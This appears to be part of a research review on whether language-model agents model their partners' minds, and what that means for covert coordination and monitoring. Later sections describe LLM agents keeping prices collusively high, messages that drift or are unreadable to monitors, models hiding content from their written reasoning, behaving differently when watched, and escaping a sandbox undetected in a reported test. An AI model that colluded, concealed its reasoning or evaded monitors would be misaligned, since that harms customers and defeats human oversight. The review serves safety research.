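*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tests whether instructing an agent to reason about its partner changes its behaviour in the expected way. The title suggests agents that understand their partner and then fail to act on it, but the reported experiments don't measure how accurate the agents' beliefs are.

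One agent knows which of two boxes holds a reward, and the other doesn't. For ten rounds they move, turn and show facial expressions, and in every third round they also talk. The box nearest the uninformed agent then opens. The informed agent has to help its partner or, in the competitive version, mislead it. The researchers tell the informed agent either to act directly on its own preferences or to consider what its partner believes. In the competitive version, an agent that ignores its partner's beliefs should walk to the reward and reveal the location, while one that considers them should steer its partner to the empty box.

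None of the 11 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, behaved as expected across the four conditions. Most signalled no consistent direction through their movements and gaze. One model with 14 billion parameters signalled clearly when cooperating, but its partner's choices were almost unrelated to the signals. Many models also tended to choose the same box regardless of where the reward was. A reference system with an explicit theory-of-mind module succeeded in all four conditions, but that module was hand-designed, like the table of who knows what in Sclar and colleagues' game.

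These models often failed at steps that come before reasoning about a partner, such as moving in a consistent direction. Yan and colleagues tested only open models with up to 15 billion parameters and warn that larger ones might do better. Their results show that telling small models to consider a partner's beliefs isn't enough, a narrower finding than the title implies.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports more broadly that what models predict in words doesn't consistently match what they do. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) cautions against crediting agents with too much understanding, because they may coordinate better, mention their partners often and predict their partners' actions correctly without attributing mental states to them. If a partner is already carrying a plate to the table, for example, an agent can predict its next step by assuming that it will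 continue.

### Ten agents guessing one number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of ten agents that could not send messages. Each agent picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't see each other's guesses or know how many others were playing.

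Suppose ten agents must guess numbers that add up to 87. If they all guess 8, the total is 80, and if they all guess 9, it is 90. Agents that follow the same rule will keep jumping between the two totals. To reach 87, they need to make different guesses, such as seven guessing 9 and three guessing 8.

Riedl compared three prompts, each with 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the persona and told agents to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust their own guess "to complement the group".

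The analysis looks for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but none provides alone. If two people each toss a coin, neither coin tells you whether the results match, but both together tell you for certain. Redundancy is the opposite case, in which each source provides the same information. One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's current error *V* predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses *X* do:

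$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{10}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

A positive *S* means that the total carries more information about the group's future than the sum of what each guess carries on its own. A group can score highly and still play badly, for example by swinging back and forth.

Riedl found signs of synergy under all three prompts. In a second test, based on pairs of agents, only 18% of groups showed significant synergy under the third prompt, compared with 37% under the plain prompt and 44% with personas. Personas led some agents to guess consistently lower than others. These differences were stronger under the third prompt, and the guesses of three agents taken together also helped predict the group's next error, which they didn't do under the other two prompts. Riedl interprets this as agents taking complementary roles in pursuit of the shared goal.

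Theory of mind is a less convincing explanation for this because the prompt explicitly asked for complementary behaviour. A fairer control would tell agents to keep a consistent distance above or below the midpoint, without mentioning other agents. The agents' written reasoning does include predictions of others' behaviour. For example, one agent rounded its guess down because others might round up. But the game does not require agents to represent what others know, since they all receive the same feedback.

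The complementary roles also didn't clearly improve results, since GPT-4.1 groups succeeded about equally often under all three prompts. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
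| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Most of the improvement came from the personas. Adding the instruction to think about others coincided with lower success in three of the four models, although some of these differences could be due to chance. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck reasoning about what the others might be doing. Riedl reduced the problem by telling them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

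Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, restate the earlier analysis of these experiments without testing new groups. They argue that theory of mind plays a similar role in teams of people and AI. In research by Riedl and Weidmann, people's theory of mind predicted how well they worked with an AI but not how well they worked alone. For a person with no theory of mind, the estimated benefit of AI was close to zero (−0.07), but the uncertainty interval ran from −0.84 to 0.70, which doesn't rule out a substantial benefit.

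### Sending probabilities instead of decisions

Agents can sometimes work together better because their messages contain more useful information, regardless of what they understand about each other. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that send only their preferred action with agents that send a probability for each action.

Their mathematical example involves three hidden facts, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees *b*₁ and *b*₃, Bob sees *b*₂, and the probability that "yes" is the right answer is

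$$p=0.5+0.2\,b_1+0.15\,b_1b_2+0.1\,b_1b_2b_3$$

If *b*₁ is +1, Alice's first estimate is 0.70 and she says "yes". Bob's estimate is then 0.85 if *b*₂ is +1 and 0.55 if it is −1. He says "yes" in both cases, so Alice learns nothing about *b*₂. If he sends his estimate instead, she can work out *b*₂ and combine it with *b*₃. When *b*₂ is −1 and *b*₃ is +1, the true probability is 0.45, so the best answer is "no". Agents that exchange only decisions choose the worse answer here and in the equivalent cases where *b*₁ is −1, which together make up a quarter of all cases.

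Both kinds of agent in this example reason perfectly about what the other's messages imply, so the difference comes only from the content of the messages.

Real language models are less dependable. Shi and colleagues gave two agents different halves of a 6 × 6 maze and had them exchange four rounds of messages about the next move. For three of the four models tested, sending probabilities was no better than sending decisions. The probabilities were poorly calibrated, so moves that a model gave a 70% chance, for instance, were not right about 70% of the time. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each agent's probabilities, using those probabilities and the partner's previous ones. For every model, this at least doubled the success rate after four rounds compared with uncorrected probabilities.

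The correcting network predicts the correct move, not anything about the partner. But some of its benefit had little to do with communication. The mazes run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with equal chances of down and right worked about as well as the network. For GPT-5, the network worked slightly better.

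Shi and colleagues also let agents send their full written responses. The success rate fell to almost zero for both models tested, although one of them solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. A longer message may contain more information and still be less useful, because the receiver has to find and use the part that matters.

### Training models to reason about minds

If language models are poor at tailoring messages, developers could try rewarding them for correctly answering questions about what people believe. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model this way on three sets of questions. On one set, about conversations that people join and leave, accuracy rose from 27% to 91.5%. Asked to list who knew a particular fact in such conversations, the same model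 scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43%. On a separate benchmark, seven trained versions of the model scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model.

Another result suggests what the model learned instead. Questions about nested beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks an object is, normally get harder as the nesting gets deeper. But after training on only the first three levels, the model did best on the fourth.

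| Levels of belief in the question | Before training | After training on levels 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 34.2% | 94.2% |

Sarangi and Salam think the model exploited patterns in the template-based stories. This is plausible, especially because another copy trained only on fourth-level questions fell to 35% on the simplest ones. The experiment used one small model and written questions, so it does not show whether larger models, or agents that learn by working with partners, would acquire something more general.

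Later work uses training signals closer to communication. *ToM2Vec* (2026) trains an agent to predict the internal activity of its partner's network. During training, the partner is a copy of the same model, but the results carried over to other partners, including a stronger proprietary model. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains speakers with a model of where a listener looks while interpreting a description. One version cut the average description from 15.4 words to 4, and another raised success with human listeners by 4.8 percentage points. These speakers learned what listeners in general find easy to use, which is a different skill from noticing what a particular listener hasn't seen.

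### How well current models fit messages to their partners

Recent tests suggest that language-model agents tailor messages to their recipients, but unreliably. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) puts agents in 160 workplace scenarios where some facts are public, some are for particular colleagues and some are secret. The best model scored 0.62 out of 1 for handling this information. In *SocialGym* (2026), GPT-5-mini never gave away a secret word in its clues, but in 70% of its games it named the word afterwards, while explaining its suspicions in the discussion.

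Agents can fail to share information for reasons other than a poor understanding of other minds. In one kind of test, every member of a group knows facts that favour a wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what each member knows privately. *Consilience* (2026) describes 65 such tasks on which groups of language models repeat many of the mistakes that human groups make. People have theory of mind and still spend most of a discussion on what everyone already knows. The models may have learned this habit from human text, or may not recognise which of their facts are important.

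An explicit partner model helps in some settings. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) reports an experiment with people and a robot. A system that inferred its human partner's goal finished in 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 for a version without that inference. The experiment tested inference about goals, not knowledge, and the system updated its estimate only about twice per task.

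The tailoring claim is therefore still plausible for language models, but nobody has tested it strictly. An agent that can describe its partner's beliefs but still sends the wrong message doesn't refute the claim, since a partner model could be necessary without being enough. A language model that tailors its messages well wouldn't easily refute it either, because the model may have learned a partner model from the many stories in its training data about what different characters know.

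The models in these tests are also no longer the strongest available, and their successors may score much higher. Higher scores alone would not show that an agent tailors its messages to what its partner knows, because it could solve the picture-frame task by always announcing everything it knows. Better evidence would be an agent that passed on the instruction about cabinet 43 when its partner had missed it and saved its only message when the partner had already read it.

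## What this means for covert coordination and for monitoring messages

Language models' patchy record at tailoring messages would be reassuring if agents needed a model of each other's minds to develop a useful private code. Developers could then test a group of agents for theory of mind before deploying it, and agents that failed would be unable to coordinate secretly.

Urn learners and robots with thirty connections developed useful codes without modelling a partner's mind, so the lack of such a model does not rule out covert coordination. Agents may also be able to coordinate without a code. Economists have tested this possibility at length, because sellers that keep prices high together harm their customers even if they never exchange a message.

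### High prices without messages

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that repeatedly set prices for similar products. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. With demand scaled to 100 potential buyers, each firm earns 22.3 per round at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price. But each firm is tempted to undercut the other, because if it cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.65 and the other doesn't, its profit rises to about 41 while the other's falls to about 20.

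A Q-learning program sets each firm's price. It keeps a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the long-run value of charging price *a* when the two firms' last prices were *s*. After each round it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here π is the profit just earned, *s*′ is the new pair of prices, α sets the speed of learning and δ sets the weight on future profits. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but early in training it often tries prices at random. It treats the rival's last price like any other fact about the market and makes no explicit prediction of the rival's next price.

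After hundreds of thousands of rounds, prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly level and far above the competitive one. Substantial collusion persisted with three or four firms. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The researchers interpreted this as punishment, which would mean the programs had learned a fairly sophisticated way to discipline a rival.

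A recent audit makes that unlikely. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and reproduced the pattern. The researchers then switched off learning. When they forced a program to raise its price, the rival cut its own in 960 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. They also paired the programs with a scripted rival that kept its price high until someone undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it.

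The threat wouldn't have worked on a capable opponent, because an optimal response to the partner's fixed strategy would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. Prices stayed high because both programs stopped experimenting before they tried the more profitable changes.

The tables contain a partner model in the loosest sense, because the estimated value of a high price depends on the partner also charging a high price. But this model covers little beyond the situations that the training partner produces. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, pairs that had trained together averaged 0.67, while programs paired with programs from other runs averaged 0.13. Chauhan and Bera found the same failure in cross-play with learned codes.

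### Training time and realism

It is less clear that such programs could raise prices in a real market. They need roughly one million rounds of training. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares this with data in which prices change about once an hour, a rate at which training would take 114 years. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but a review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), describes a study in which collusion broke down when the trained programs moved to a different market. The review also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Training time is less of an obstacle for more advanced algorithms, which learned to collude much faster in some runs of the same simulated market.

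The results also depend on the market and the algorithm. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso let programs choose among 200 prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.23. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had competitive prices.

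The exceptions count against the hopeful inference. Two copies of UCB, an algorithm that learns only from its own profits, kept prices at 93% of the way from cost to the highest permitted price. Weighted fictitious play, which predicts the rival's price from past prices and chooses the best reply, ended with competitive prices in six of its seven pairings. So in this market, the agent that predicted its partner's behaviour mostly helped to keep prices down, probably because it looked only one round ahead, where undercutting is profitable. An agent that also predicted how its rival would react later might not undercut.

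*Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites research on real petrol markets in which adopting pricing software raised margins only where a market had more than one station. This suggests that the software softened competition, since better estimates of demand should also have helped stations without a rival. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses German petrol stations as a case study of collusion, which it treats as a type of failure distinct from miscoordination and conflict. However, firms rarely disclose how their software works, so the data can't show whether the programs learned to coordinate or what they represented about each other.

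### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need a training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the market from the 2020 study for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The researchers told the agents to pursue long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or revealing that the competitor was a program.

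The researchers ran each of two prompts 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The first, which repeated the importance of profit, brought the firms close to monopoly profits. The second, which mentioned selling more by undercutting, led to an average price of 1.69. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran the first prompt with GPT-5.2, which averaged 1.79.

| Agents in the same simulated market | Rounds | Average final price (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) |
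|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs that trained together | 2 million | 0.67 |
| Q-learning programs paired with strangers | No further training | 0.13 |
| GPT-4, prompt that mentions undercutting | 300 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt that stresses profit | 300 | 0.70 |

In their plans, the agents sometimes warned against starting a price war, which implies a prediction about the rival's behaviour. To test whether such predictions mattered, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting. The first raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, and the second lowered it by 0.038. Both replacements also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

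So the written predictions affect prices, though the effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. Retaliation was also mild. With the prompt that stressed profit, when one agent cut its price by 0.10, the other's cut in the next round averaged about 0.01, too weak a response to make undercutting unprofitable in this market.

Bichler and colleagues found that prices depended heavily on what the agents could see. Agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high even in the harsher market. Agents that received only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. The rival's behaviour was discussed in 96–99% of the agents' written notes when they had full histories and could see rival prices, compared with 3–6% when they had summaries and rival prices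 were hidden.

This suggests that predicting the rival helps language models keep prices high. But hiding the rival's prices also removes the information an agent needs to follow a simple rule, such as matching the last price it saw. In one run, a language model faced a program that raised its price after a sale and lowered it when it made no sale. From the third round, the language model matched the program's price. They split the sales, so the program kept raising its price, and both reached the price ceiling in round 21. The program had no model of its partner, and the language model could have played its part just by copying the program's price.

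### A drifted code, silent coordination and concealment

Agents that start with human language might gradually change how they use it if training rewards only their joint results. This could happen without anyone intending it, and without the agents modelling each other or an overseer. A monitor that assumes the words keep their original meanings could misread the messages, as an observer could with the opposed pairs in *Successful Misunderstandings*.

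Programs can coordinate through actions, such as setting high prices, which may leave no message to read. Q-learning programs have kept prices high without explicitly predicting each other, and language models may do so partly by predicting each other's behaviour. Neither needs to consider what an overseer knows. *Learning to Charge More* explains that US law generally requires an agreement, so high prices set by programs that never communicate are generally lawful.

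Deliberate concealment is different because it requires an agent to represent something about its overseer, such as what the overseer can see or would object to. Only here would weak theory of mind be somewhat reassuring. Even then, a poor score on a theory-of-mind test is limited evidence, since the agent may represent its overseer in a way the test doesn't measure.

Concealment can also arise without intent, as deception did among Floreano and colleagues' robots. If training penalised agents whenever a monitor flagged a message, reward alone could favour messages that the monitor doesn't flag. The agents would then have adapted to the monitor's behaviour, whether or not they modelled its knowledge.

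### What each check can establish

| Check | Drifted code | Coordination through actions | Deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | May give the wrong meaning | Finds nothing if there are no messages | Finds only what agents write openly |
| Decoding with probes | Can show which facts the messages carry | Can show what agents represent about each other | Can find hidden facts, if researchers know what to look for |
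| Replacing or removing messages | Shows whether receivers use them | Works only if researchers change what agents see of each other | Can show that a message matters, even if nobody can read it |
| Pairing agents with strangers | Reveals a code specific to one pair | Reveals a habit specific to one pair | Misses a method that all the agents share |

Reading what agents write is most useful when they have no reason to hide anything. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models that could communicate used the opportunity to collude, and a reader might well have caught that. But the replacement test showed that GPT-4's written plans affected its prices, which reading the plans alone could not have shown. Bichler and colleagues cite work in which reasoning models reached collusive outcomes that didn't always show in their written reasoning. Asking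 the model isn't enough either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not.

Probes could help with a drifted code because they don't assume that words keep their usual meanings. But a probe for product costs would miss an agreement about which customers each firm should serve, and no probe can show that the receiver uses the information.

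Interventions can show whether one agent is responding to another, even when the two exchange no messages. Hiding a rival's price is like silencing a channel, and in Bichler and colleagues' experiments it was among the changes that lowered prices most. The direction of an intervention also matters, because forced price rises were needed to show that the Q-learning programs weren't reacting specifically to undercutting. Changing one message and seeing a response shows that the message matters, but a monitor needs to try several different changes to work out why.

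Pairing agents with strangers clearly exposed the Q-learning programs' convention. It could also serve as a remedy, but only temporarily. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired their programs and let them keep learning, the programs partly recovered their high profits after tens of thousands of rounds. Language models are a harder case because they share so much training data. Fish and colleagues paired agents that had different prompts, and both still charged more than the competitive price. Good performance with strangers therefore doesn't rule out a shared convention, since the agents may have brought the same one to every pairing.

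### Agents that exchange internal vectors

Deployed language-model agents communicate in text, according to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) and *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026). Researchers are developing alternatives in which one model passes lists of numbers from its internal layers directly to another. As a model reads, it stores such numbers for every word or part of a word, and it uses this cache when it writes. A model that receives the sender's cache can continue almost as if it had read the same text and done the same processing.

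*Agent Primitives* (2026) joins the sender's cache to the receiver's own, which assumes both agents use the same model. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) instead passes the sender's final-layer activity through a small trained adapter and inserts the result into the receiver's input. Adapters can also connect different models. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), this kind of exchange beat both text and an earlier cache method in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports a version 8.5 times faster than text.

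The advantage of internal channels over text is still uncertain. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* cites a controlled study in which an internal channel matched text but never beat it. Zhang and Emu's comparisons are another reason for caution, because much of one channel's benefit remained when the receiver got a message about the wrong problem.

Neither agent has to model its partner for these channels to work. The training software fits the adapter to both models, much as DIAL adjusted senders to their receivers, so the agents avoid the joint discovery problem. The messages are also unreadable from the start, although neither agent is hiding anything. A monitor therefore couldn't rely on the agents' weak theory of mind to prevent unreadable messages.

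Some checks are still possible. *Draft-KV* (2026) trains its messages so that a model can reconstruct text from them, and tests whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which message arrives. Reconstruction would give monitors something to read, but they would also need to check that the text includes everything the receiver uses. *KVMARK* (2026) marks caches to protect their integrity as they pass between agents, but an unaltered cache could still contain information a monitor would want to know.

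### Text is becoming less revealing

Text is easier to monitor than vectors, but it may be losing some of that advantage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the institute's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

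According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out without being told to.

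In another test, models were asked to escape an isolated computing environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complex actions.

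These tests are more relevant to concealment than to private codes, because they measure how much a model can do without an overseer noticing. They don't show that groups of agents develop such codes. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. A model might do this because it represents what an overseer would see, or because it has learned to respond to certain cues. The bonobo results with barriers are ambiguous in the same way. Developers can act on AISI's finding without knowing which explanation is right. Comparing a model's behaviour with and without apparent monitoring tests the risk more directly than asking it questions about other people's beliefs.
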